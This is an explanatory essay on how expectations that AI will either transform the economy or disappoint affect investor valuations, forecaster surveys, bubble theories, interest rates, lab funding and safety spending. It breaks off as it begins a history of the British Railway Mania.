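# How two-outcome expectations about AI shape safety spending and racing at AI labs

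## What it means to expect one of two outcomes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do almost all intellectual work at least as well as people. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. They and their suppliers are spending so much on chips and data centres that only very large future revenues could repay it. Many of the people who fund and run this work expect that AI will either transform the economy or fall far short and lose investors most of their money. They give little weight to anything in between. That expectation affects how investors value the companies, how hard the companies race each other, and their safety spending, meaning the money, staff or computing power they use to make their AI systems less likely to cause harm.

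### Two peaks and the average between them

Someone unsure about a future quantity can assign probabilities to its possible values. For next year's rainfall, the probabilities form a single peak, with the average near it. A bimodal expectation has two peaks, with most of the probability on two separate outcomes and little on the range between them.

Take a lab, the common word for a company that develops advanced AI, that can spend 100 on a build-out of data centres. (The unit could be millions or billions.) With probability 0.3 the technology succeeds and the build-out pays 500. With probability 0.7 it disappoints and the build-out pays 20. The expected payoff weights each result by its probability:

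0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 20 = 150 + 14 = 164

But neither outcome pays close to 164; the closer one is 144 away. 164 is the average over many such bets, and the lab makes only one. An outsider who saw only the average would think the project had a decent margin, while the lab expects either to gain 400 or to lose 80.

Economists usually judge an investment by its net present value, which is its expected future receipts, discounted to today, minus its cost. Discounting accounts for the return that money could earn if it were received now instead of later. At a yearly rate r, a receipt of X in t years is worth X / (1 + r)^t today, so at 10% a payment of 500 five years away is worth about 310 now, and one ten years away about 193. If the 500 and the 20 in the example are already discounted to today, the build-out has a net present value of 164 − 100 = 64. The standard rule is to go ahead with any project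 whose net present value is above zero.

Under that rule, a lab can be quite pessimistic and still build. With a success probability of p, the expected payoff is 20 + 480p, which exceeds the cost of 100 once p passes one in six. A lab that puts success at 20% should therefore build and one that puts it at 15% should not, though both think failure is far more likely. The shape of the belief doesn't affect the decision under this rule, since a guaranteed payoff of 164 has the same value as a 30% chance of success. Shape does matter when the lab could wait and learn more before it spends, or when it builds with borrowed money.

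### Payoff, timing and safety

People who speak of AI as all or nothing may mean that commercial returns will be either huge or poor, that AGI will come either soon or much later, or that advanced AI will either turn out fine or end in catastrophe. A person can consistently hold any one of these beliefs without holding the others.

*The Two AIs* separates payoff from timing with a hypothetical case in which an AI bubble bursts in 2027 and AGI still emerges by 2030. Share prices can multiply or collapse when investors' mood changes, while data, hardware and energy supply grow only as fast as physical limits allow. AGI could also arrive early and earn its makers little, if several companies reached it together and competed the price down, so that customers kept most of the gain. Safety is separate from both payoff and timing, because a system could be dangerous whether it was a commercial success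 or belonged to a failing company.

The "timing" of AI can refer to several dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists (usually inside the company that built it) from when it enters widely used products and when it measurably changes productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that the review cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

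Timing also affects payoff through discounting. The same 500 loses more than a third of its present value if it comes in ten years instead of five, so a late success can be worth little more to an investor than a partial failure.

Describing beliefs about safety requires two more terms. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard rate of 2% a year gives about a 9.6% chance of disaster over five years. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it. Suppose the build-out in the example also carried a 2% chance of an accident that cost outsiders 5,000. The expected harm would be 100, more than the project's whole net value of 64. The lab would still value the project at 64 unless law, insurance or conscience made it count the harm.

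### One uncertain forecaster or two confident camps

Suppose the average answer to a survey puts a 30% probability on a payoff of 500 and a 70% probability on a payoff of 20. Every respondent might hold exactly that view, or 30% of them might be certain of the higher payoff and the other 70% certain of the lower one. The average would be the same in both cases.

The variance of a pooled forecast equals the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their averages. In the first survey, all of it comes from each person's own uncertainty, while in the second, all of it comes from disagreement between people. The two groups would also act differently. A confident believer values the build-out at 400 and a confident doubter at −80, and neither sees much point in insurance or further research. Someone who thinks both outcomes are possible values it at 64 and would pay to find out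 which one to expect.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) has this problem in its survey of economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its pooled distributions combine each respondent's own uncertainty with disagreement between respondents. For the labour-force forecasts that it pooled, the survey asked each person for a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile. Those three numbers are enough to measure how widely a person's belief is spread, but not to count its peaks. In the lab example they would be 20, 20 and 500, but a belief with plenty of weight between 20 and 500 could produce them too.

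Better data would include each person's probabilities over the whole range of outcomes, and repeated answers from the same people. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks named individuals because an average can shift just because different people are answering. It shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Such shifts suggest real uncertainty, because strong evidence should move an unsure person far more than a convinced one. Evidence that is four times as likely if AI succeeds than if it doesn't raises a 30% probability of success to about 63%, but a 1% probability to only about 4%.

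Some disagreement does look like a division into camps. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. A quarter of experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. AI has since solved one, as Benjamin Todd notes in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. The split over safety seems more persistent. The review describes a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts spent months in structured discussion of AI risk and still disagreed substantially afterward.

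### Who expects two outcomes

The technology writer M.G. Siegler gives the clearest statement of the commercial version in *AGI or Bust* (2025), which argues that OpenAI had raised and promised so much money that its business could work only if it reached AGI. AI that worked well at a smaller scale would not be enough, and even a slower timetable than expected could deter the spending that chipmakers and cloud companies had come to depend on. Siegler does not think the technology itself is all or nothing, and calls it incredible and already transformative. On this account, the financing makes the outcome binary. A company with very large fixed commitments can fail on revenues that would be ample for a smaller one, so the distribution of its possible outcomes can have two peaks even if the distribution for AI's usefulness has only one. The article is commentary, so it shows that the belief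 circulates but not how many investors hold it.

Todd argues that AI will either become good enough to pay for its own growth and do much of the research before computing power and the research workforce become hard to expand, or progress will slow. The computing power available for AI has been growing about threefold a year, and 80,000 Hours expects that to become hard to sustain after about 2028. AI chips already take around half of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading ones, so further growth will soon have to wait for new factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. Todd estimates that even at maximum production, the supply of computing power might then grow by only about 50% a year. The research workforce also cannot keep doubling indefinitely. Todd expects the outcome to be decided between roughly 2028 and 2032,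 and expects the yearly chance of reaching AGI to fall substantially if it has not come by then.

A pattern like that can make summary figures misleading. Suppose that AGI, if it has not already arrived, has a 12% chance of arriving each year from 2027 to 2031 and a 3% chance each year after that. The median arrival date is then 2033, but the chance of arrival in 2033 itself is only about 1.5%, compared with 12% in 2027. The median falls in the long, low tail that follows the curve's one early peak.

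Todd's own probabilities are less stark than the slogan "AGI by 2030 or a slowdown", because they include a middle outcome. He gives 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one in which transformative systems arrive before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and warns that each could move by 25 points depending on the day. AI would still have commercial value in the slow scenario, which includes a lot of automation.

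The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this they derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up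 that large by November was less than 4%.

METR's estimate is loose, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues say they published in haste and may have made modelling errors, but several cruder extrapolations still give them dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their forecast has one sharp early peak in timing, and they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. They make no prediction about profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected similar revisions after METR's report, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in 2025 that AGI was not around the corner and now expects superintelligence by 2030. The same round-up includes a section on the many who remain sceptical.

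A broader panel gives dates a generation later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To meet the question's demanding standard, a system had to be commercially available and beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

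Differences in definition don't explain much of this gap. The AI Futures Project's white-collar threshold, AI better than top human experts at virtually everything, is if anything the higher bar, yet its forecasters expect it decades sooner. The survey's timing explains some of the gap, since the panel answered in April and May 2026, before the evidence that moved the others. The panel was also behind on near-term progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. A chart of both groups' forecasts would show two peaks, one before 2030 and one around mid-century, though perhaps no individual forecast in either group has two.

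### The case for the middle

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the main argument against two-outcome thinking in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They hold that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* examines the assumptions behind that timescale. Electricity is the standard precedent, since productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later companion to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize their causal account of how AI and society affect each other more than any particular forecast. If they are right, AI's effects will most likely be large, useful and gradual, an outcome that has almost no probability under a two-peaked belief.

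Survey evidence mostly suggests that expectations have one peak rather than two. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 and about 30% to everything lower, a distribution with a single peak at level 8. Averages can hide peaks in individual forecasts, but individual answers are also available. Among experts who answered the question in both rounds, 53% gave level 8 their highest probability in the second round, up from 38% nine months earlier.

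Economists lean the same way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress. They expected economic growth to stay near its usual pace, citing slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. Even with rapid progress, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year, with a wide uncertainty range of 1% to 7%. Offering three scenarios may draw people to the middle one, so the 47% deserves less trust than the growth forecasts.

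The other side replies that the precedents will stop applying. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, eventually producing systems capable enough to make today's obstacles irrelevant. *AI is not normal technology* argues more modestly that a change can be gradual and still differ in kind from anything before it. Sarma and colleagues add that software spreads faster than wiring did (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and that capable systems might help deploy themselves.

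When Karger and colleagues broke down the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy, most of it came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. Better AI alone may not settle the question of economic effects, so the progress of 2026 is stronger evidence against late dates for AGI than against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Their case would weaken sharply if AI took over AI research and the gains spread quickly into other industries, and only the first has visibly begun.

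The possibility of a middle outcome also changes the lab's bet in a way that net present value does not reflect. Someone who expects gradual progress might give the build-out a 10% chance of paying 500, a 60% chance of paying 180 and a 30% chance of paying 20.

| Belief about the build-out | Possible payoffs (probability) | Expected payoff | Net present value | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
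| Two-peaked | 500 (0.3), 20 (0.7) | 164 | 64 | 70% |
| Mostly in the middle | 500 (0.1), 180 (0.6), 20 (0.3) | 164 | 64 | 30% |
| Certain | 164 (1.0) | 164 | 64 | 0% |

All three labs would build, each with the same expected gain, but the lab that expects one of two outcomes would do so knowing that it will probably lose most of its money.

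## How investors price a technology that may transform the economy or disappoint

A share is a claim on a company's profits for as long as the company lasts, so its price depends on guesses about decades of growth. When AI shares trade at very high multiples of current profits, many observers suspect a bubble, meaning a period in which an asset's price exceeds what its expected payments justify. Economists have several theories of why prices soar during technological booms, and in some of them there is no bubble, even if prices later collapse.

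### Uncertain growth

The simplest formula for a share price, the Gordon growth model, assumes that dividends grow at a constant rate g forever and that investors discount them at a rate r. If the next dividend is D, the discounted payments are D/(1 + r), then D(1 + g)/(1 + r)², and so on. As long as g is below r, they add up to D/(r − g), so the ratio of price to dividend is

P/D = 1 / (r − g)

With a discount rate (r) of 10% and dividend growth (g) of 5%, a share is worth 20 times its next dividend. Suppose instead that growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. Average growth is still 5%, but the share is worth 12.5 times its next dividend if growth is slow and 50 times if it is fast, for an average of 31.25. The good outcome adds 30 to the multiple and the bad one subtracts 7.5, so uncertainty alone raises the price by more than half.

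Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, argued that uncertainty about growth could justify the prices of technology shares at their peak in March 2000. Critics had calculated that internet companies would need implausible growth to justify those prices. Pástor and Veronesi replied that these calculations treated growth as known. At a discount rate of 20%, a price of 50 times dividends requires 18% growth if investors are sure of the rate. If they think it could lie anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough. Pástor and Veronesi then used a fuller model, in which competition eventually erodes a company's extra profits, to estimate how uncertain investors must have been to pay the peak prices. The required uncertainty was high but plausible, because it would also produce price swings about as large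 as the real ones.

The 13.06% example depends heavily on its most hopeful cases. Its growth rates run from about 6.1% to 19.99%. At 20%, the formula would give an infinite price, and no company could grow that fast forever. The theory is also hard to test because nobody can observe investors' uncertainty directly. When Cremers and Yan tried in 2016, Pástor and Veronesi (2016), in *Uncertainty and Valuations*, disputed that the test was fair but agreed that economists need to think harder about measuring uncertainty.

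For a given range of outcomes, this effect is largest when beliefs about AI's growth have two peaks. The three labs in the earlier build-out example put the same value on a project, despite very different beliefs, because they agreed on the expected payoff. Investors who agree only on average growth expect different payoffs, because growth compounds. The effect is smaller at a higher discount rate. At 15% instead of 10%, the same uncertainty between 2% and 8% growth raises the multiple by only a tenth, from 10 to 11.

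Once investors learn the truth, the multiple moves from 31.25 to either 50 or 12.5. Half the time, someone who paid a fair price loses 60% of it, so a crash doesn't prove that the earlier price was wrong.

### Why success could lower share prices

In the first theory, prices fall if the technology disappoints. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) describe how prices could also fall because the technology succeeds.

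One model starts with an economy that runs on an old technology. A new one appears, and at first it seems as likely to lower productivity as to raise it. Switching the whole economy would be irreversible, so investors first try the technology in a tiny sector and watch the results. They switch only if the estimated gain passes a threshold, which is higher if switching is expensive, if they dislike risk or if they are still very unsure of the gain.

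While the sector is tiny, investors can diversify away the risk of its failure by owning many other shares, so they don't demand extra return for bearing it. As general adoption comes closer, everyone's income starts to depend on the same technology, and no mix of shares offers protection. Investors then demand a higher return, which raises the discount rate, r. If good news raised expected growth from 5% to 6% but also raised the discount rate from 10% to 13%, the multiple in the Gordon formula would fall from 20 to about 14.

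Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories in which a new technology started with about a 2% chance of general adoption. In the histories that ended in adoption, the new companies' market value rose steeply relative to the book value of their capital and then fell, taking five years on average to go from peak to trough. Investors in the model make no mistakes, and they earn a fair return for their risk on average across all the histories, including the many in which the technology never caught on. The bubble appears only in hindsight, among the technologies that succeeded.

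*This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out*, a 2025 column republished by Advisor Perspectives, applied the theory to AI and argued that share prices should fall relative to profits as AI's importance became clear. But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found that the predicted price fall depends on an artificial assumption that society decides whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date and can never adopt it later. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting now, so risk jumps. When Gutierrez and Ready let people adopt at any time, each piece of good news brought adoption slightly closer, risk rose smoothly, and share prices climbed throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had also solved the version with flexible timing, but reported only the ratio of market to book value, which does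 rise and fall.

Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the theory's distinctive pattern, falling prices alongside rising profits. They didn't find it in the dot-com crash, when technology companies' profitability fell along with their share prices. They also didn't find it among the companies held by five AI-focused funds, whose profits and share prices both rose from October 2022 to December 2025. The comparison with AI is weak evidence, because nobody can measure precisely how close an economy is to general adoption. Still, their criticism of the model is convincing. It doesn't affect the first theory, because uncertainty about growth raises prices whether or not adoption later lowers them.

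### Paying more than the dividends are worth

Three other theories explain why people might knowingly pay more for a share than they think its dividends are worth.

*Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003), by José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong, models two groups of investors who disagree because each is too confident in a different source of information. Investors cannot bet on a price fall by selling borrowed shares (short selling), so pessimists can only stay out of the market. A share therefore gives its owner the dividends plus an option to sell to the other group whenever that group becomes more hopeful.

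In a simple example, a share will pay 500 if AI succeeds and 20 if it doesn't. All investors put the probability of success at 30%, so they value the payments at 164. Next year a benchmark result and a revenue report will come out, each independently with an even chance of being good or bad. One group of investors will judge AI's prospects only by the benchmark, and the other only by the revenue. Good news on its chosen measure would raise a group's probability of success to 45% and its valuation to 236, while bad news would lower them to 15% and 92. The more hopeful group will set next year's price. The chance that at least one group gets good news is three in four, so the expected price is 0.75 × 236 + 0.25 × 92 = 200. Ignoring discounting, investors will pay 200 today for payments they all value at 164, because they can resell the share next year.

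This theory fits AI because people who track AI's capabilities and people who track its revenue often draw opposite conclusions from the same month's news. It predicts heavy trading along with high prices, both of which are easy to observe. It should apply better to listed chipmakers and cloud companies than to private labs, whose shares are rarely traded.

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), ask why professional investors who recognise a bubble don't end it by selling. In their model, less informed buyers push the price up faster than the return on safe assets. At some point the price passes what the asset is worth, and professionals notice one after another, without knowing how many noticed before them. The bubble bursts once enough of them have sold, or at a final date if they never do. Someone who sells early misses further gains, and someone who sells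 late suffers the crash. A professional does best to stay in as long as

chance of a crash per year × share of value lost in a crash < yearly growth of the price − safe return

If the price is growing at 30% a year, safe assets pay 5% and a crash would wipe out 40%, holding on is worthwhile until the yearly chance of a crash reaches 62.5%. A bubble can therefore last long after every professional knows about it, and a minor news item can end it by prompting many of them to sell at once. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in 2004 that hedge funds held large positions in technology shares during the dot-com boom and sold many of them before the prices fell. If AI investors behave the same way, the fact that well-informed investors hold AI shares is weak evidence of what the shares are worth. The theory assumes that there are less informed buyers, but doesn't explain why they are optimistic.

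*Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles* (Peter DeMarzo, Ron Kaniel and Ilan Kremer, 2008) explains how bubbles can form even among informed investors who agree with each other. The investors in its model care only about their own consumption, but they compete with their peers for things in limited supply, which become unaffordable to them if everyone else gets rich.

Suppose a share in an AI company costs 100 and pays 500 if AI succeeds, which has a probability of 0.15, and 20 if it fails. The expected payoff is 92, so buyers lose money on average. Suppose also that someone's neighbours have all bought the share, and that local house prices follow their wealth, so a house costs 500 if AI succeeds and 20 if it fails. A person who kept 100 in cash could afford five houses if AI failed but only a fifth of one if it succeeded. With the share, that person could afford exactly one house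 either way. A cautious person might well buy the share to avoid being poor when everyone nearby is rich. Once enough people do this, the share becomes the safer choice for each of them.

This fear is stronger when investors expect AI to pay either enormously or hardly at all, because those outcomes create the widest gap between owners and non-owners. Fund managers whose clients compare them with rivals face a similar incentive. *Technological Innovation and Real Investment Booms and Busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) extends the argument from share prices to spending on new technologies, which suggests that this motive could also lead companies to build unprofitable data centres.

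### AI shares as insurance

People might also buy AI shares because they fear what AI will do to them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a typical household that faces a small yearly chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy much richer but shifts income to the owners of AI. Much of that ownership consists of founders' stakes and other private holdings that the household can't buy. Listed AI shares are the best protection available to it, though only a partial one.

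In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Listed AI companies' dividends rise 3.2-fold. Because the household is poorer, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to it. AI shares pay most when the household most needs money, so it will pay a high price for them before a singularity happens.

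| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | Price/dividend, AI shares | Price/dividend, other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% yearly chance is enough for AI shares to trade at twice the multiple of other shares. Extinction risk lowers both multiples, because a share is worth nothing if nobody is left to own it. Most of the AI premium exists because the household can't insure itself by sharing fully in the gains. If it could, Chen's formula would put both multiples at about 9.

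AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen's preface lists some of its faults. One affects its most political claim, that households who can't insure themselves may want to block AI even when it would benefit society as a whole. The proposition is wrong as written, though Chen says it holds if one leaves out extinction risk. The price calculations don't depend on that proposition, but they do depend on listed AI companies profiting from a singularity. If competition passed the gains to customers instead, AI shares would be poor insurance. But if Chen is right that investors buy AI shares as insurance, high share prices don't show that they are optimistic about AI, or even that they think a transformation is likely.

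### A boom that leaves its capital behind

All these theories take the technology's future as given and explain what investors will pay for it. In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2025, revised July 2026), Caballero starts instead from the fact that high share prices cause investment, which changes the economy that later determines what the shares are worth. Prices that are too high to last can therefore still leave the economy permanently richer.

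Ordinarily, as companies add machines for a fixed number of workers, each new machine adds less output and the return on capital falls. AI capital, such as a data centre running trained models, does workers' tasks, so adding it resembles adding workers. Companies can expand machines and artificial labour together, and the return stays flat over a long stretch. It falls again only when AI reaches limits such as power, data or companies' ability to use it.

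The income from AI labour goes to the owners of capital. Caballero assumes that they value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer, so they accept a lower return. In a steady state, the return they require is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is their wealth, ρ measures their impatience and θ the strength of their taste for wealth. A capital stock can sustain itself if each unit pays enough to cover its own wear and this required return.

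These figures, like Caballero's, are illustrative. Capital wears out at 5% a year, ρ is 10%, θ is 0.01, and a unit of capital costs 1, so wealth equals the capital stock. Once the stock passes 60, companies start to use AI and each unit pays a flat 10% a year. At a stock of 60, a unit would need to pay 5% + 10%/1.6 = 11.25%, more than the 10% it pays. The required payout falls to 10% at a stock of 100 and 8.3% at 200. The economy therefore has a low state somewhere below 60, where capital is scarce and there is little AI, and a high state beyond 200, where AI has reached its limits. A stock of 100 is a threshold between them, and the economy can't settle there.

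Investors with correct beliefs never take the economy from the low state to the high one, because the prices that would finance the journey make sense only after enough capital is in place. Temporary over-optimism can do it. Suppose investors wrongly believe that capital earns an extra return of x a year. They bid up the price of existing capital above the cost of building more, so companies build more. The x needed to keep the economy moving toward the high state is

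x* = θ × (payout − wear) × (threshold − capital stock)

In the example, that is 2 percentage points at a stock of 60 or below, 1 point at 80 and nothing at 100. Each new data centre reduces the optimism needed to keep the boom going.

Meanwhile, the extra return never appears, and investors' belief in it fades as they learn. The belief after t years is x₀/(1 + h₀t), where x₀ is the initial belief and h₀ is the initial speed of learning. If they initially expect 4 extra points of return and h₀ is 0.25, the belief falls to 2 points after four years and 1 point after twelve. The capital stock has to pass 60 before the first date and 80 before the second. If h₀ is 1, those deadlines become one year and three years. Above some speed of learning, no initial belief is strong enough to raise the capital stock in time.

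If capital crosses the threshold before optimism fades, share prices fall but the capital remains, and the economy continues to the high state without further optimism. Interest rates rise during the boom and end up lower than before. Wages end up higher, although workers receive a smaller share of total income. If optimism fades too soon, share prices crash, the extra capital gradually wears away, and wages return to their old level without falling below it. The investors who financed the boom don't get the extra return they paid for in either case, though after a successful boom they own part of a richer economy.

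The economy in the model can settle at a low or a high level but not in between, which is a reason to expect two outcomes. The high outcome is fragile. If the example had used 10% for wear instead of 5%, the 10% payout would only have replaced worn-out capital, and there would be no high state. AI chips go out of date within a few years, while buildings and power lines last much longer, so the outcome depends heavily on what the money buys. The reassuring result on wages depends on the assumption that companies add ordinary capital in step with AI. The model also leaves out borrowing, bankruptcy and accidents.

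### What interest rates reveal

Share prices combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about who will profit from it. Government bonds pay the same whichever company wins, so their interest rates might give a cleaner measure. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, whether people expect it to go well or badly. Those who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do those who expect to be dead. A simple version of the standard theory is

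real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg + h

Here ρ is impatience again, g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and h is the yearly hazard rate of extinction. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, growth of 2% implies a rate of 5%, and growth of 10% implies a rate of 21%. A 2% hazard rate would add 2 percentage points to either rate.

In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or the market was badly wrong. The Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March 2026, covers why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

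If investors think AI will either cause a boom or disappoint, however, long-term rates rise only slightly. Say they see a 30% chance that growth will be 10% from now on and a 70% chance that it will be 2%. With the same ρ and γ, a promise to pay $1 in thirty years is worth about $0.22 today if growth is slow and $0.002 if it is fast. The probability-weighted average is $0.157, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 6.2%, compared with 5% if nobody expected a boom. Investors certain of the average growth rate, 4.4%, would demand 9.8%. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of an AI boom, but much weaker evidence that they give it no serious chance.

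In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for AGI earlier. The result held when they accounted for other economic news, and it didn't depend on any two or three releases.

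Bond investors seem to respond to new AI models by pushing interest rates down, although the simple theory says that faster progress should raise them. Under that theory, the fall would mean that the average release led investors to lower their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world of unlimited plenty) by about 0.1 percentage points. Investors would not obviously draw either conclusion from a better model.

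The other explanations that Andrews and Farboodi discuss are mostly about who gets the money. AI might enrich people who own risky assets while making the households that buy safe bonds poorer and more cautious. An abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes such a model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. AI might also send income to rich people who save most of it, as in Caballero's model, or improve government finances and make government bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi cite a study by Björkegren that found yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would fit the inequality explanations if closed models concentrate profits and open ones spread them. But the bond data aren't enough to determine which explanation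 is right, so a low interest rate alone isn't enough to infer what investors expect from AI.

### From share prices to labs' budgets

The higher a company's share price, the less ownership it gives up to raise a given amount of cash by selling new shares. A lab worth 90 before a funding round that raises 10 gives up a tenth of the company. If investors value it at 390, it gives up a fortieth. High prices also let a lab pay staff and buy other companies with shares instead of cash. Private labs benefit from high prices for listed companies because investors judge private labs partly by those prices, and because chipmakers and cloud companies with soaring shares can afford to invest in them. High share prices matter less for a lab like Google DeepMind, whose parent has large profits.

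Cheap funding can lead a lab to build things that its own managers think will lose money. The build-out described earlier costs 100 and pays either 500 or 20. If managers put the chance of success at 15%, they expect a payoff of 92, for a net present value of −8. If investors put the chance at 30%, they value the project at 164 and will pay 100 for a 61% stake. The existing owners spend nothing and keep 39%, which is worth about 36 by the managers' estimate. By the same estimate, the new investors lose about 44. A lab's spending may therefore reflect its investors' beliefs more than its managers'.

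Cheap funding also makes safety spending easier to afford, but investors have little reason to reward that spending beyond the losses it saves the lab itself. In Chen's calculations, a 20% chance that a singularity would cause extinction lowers the multiple on AI shares from 26.5 to 20.5. Removing that danger would raise the price of every AI company's shares, so a lab that paid to remove it would receive only part of the gain, and its rivals would get the rest for free.

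### Who would regret buying

If AI share prices collapse, nearly everyone who bought near the top will wish they hadn't. The theories disagree about whether those buyers would choose differently if they had only the information available at the time.

| Reason for the high price | Would buyers regret it in the strict sense? |
|---|---|
| Uncertain growth | No. They took a fair gamble and lost. |
| Risk that rises with adoption | No. The earlier price was fair for the risk at the time. |
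| Disagreement and resale | Yes, if they recognise that they trusted one source of information too much. |
| Riding a bubble | Not the professionals, even those who sold too late. The less informed buyers would. |
| Fear of falling behind peers | Not individually, since each would do the same again if the others did. |
| Insurance against AI | No more than people regret fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down. |
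| Caballero's temporary optimism | Only if the initial belief was unreasonable on the evidence they had. |

Fear of falling behind peers is the only motive that can leave every buyer worse off even when each acts sensibly. In the housing example, if all the neighbours had kept their cash, each could still have afforded one house, and none would have made an investment that loses 8% on average. They would all have welcomed a rule against buying. In Caballero's model, such a rule could be a serious mistake, because workers gain permanently from a boom that lasts long enough, even though its investors overpaid.

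## What the railway and telecom booms did to money and to safety

People usually compare investment in AI to the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, the American railroad boom that ended in 1873 and the telecom boom of 1996 to 2002. Each time, investors paid for a huge physical network before anyone knew how many customers it would have. These cases show how such booms tend to end and what happens to safety along the way.

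### The British Railway Mania

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. A few railway companies earned profits of 10% a year while government bonds paid about 3%, and investors came to expect similar profits from new lines. Each new line needed Parliament's permission, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of new line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

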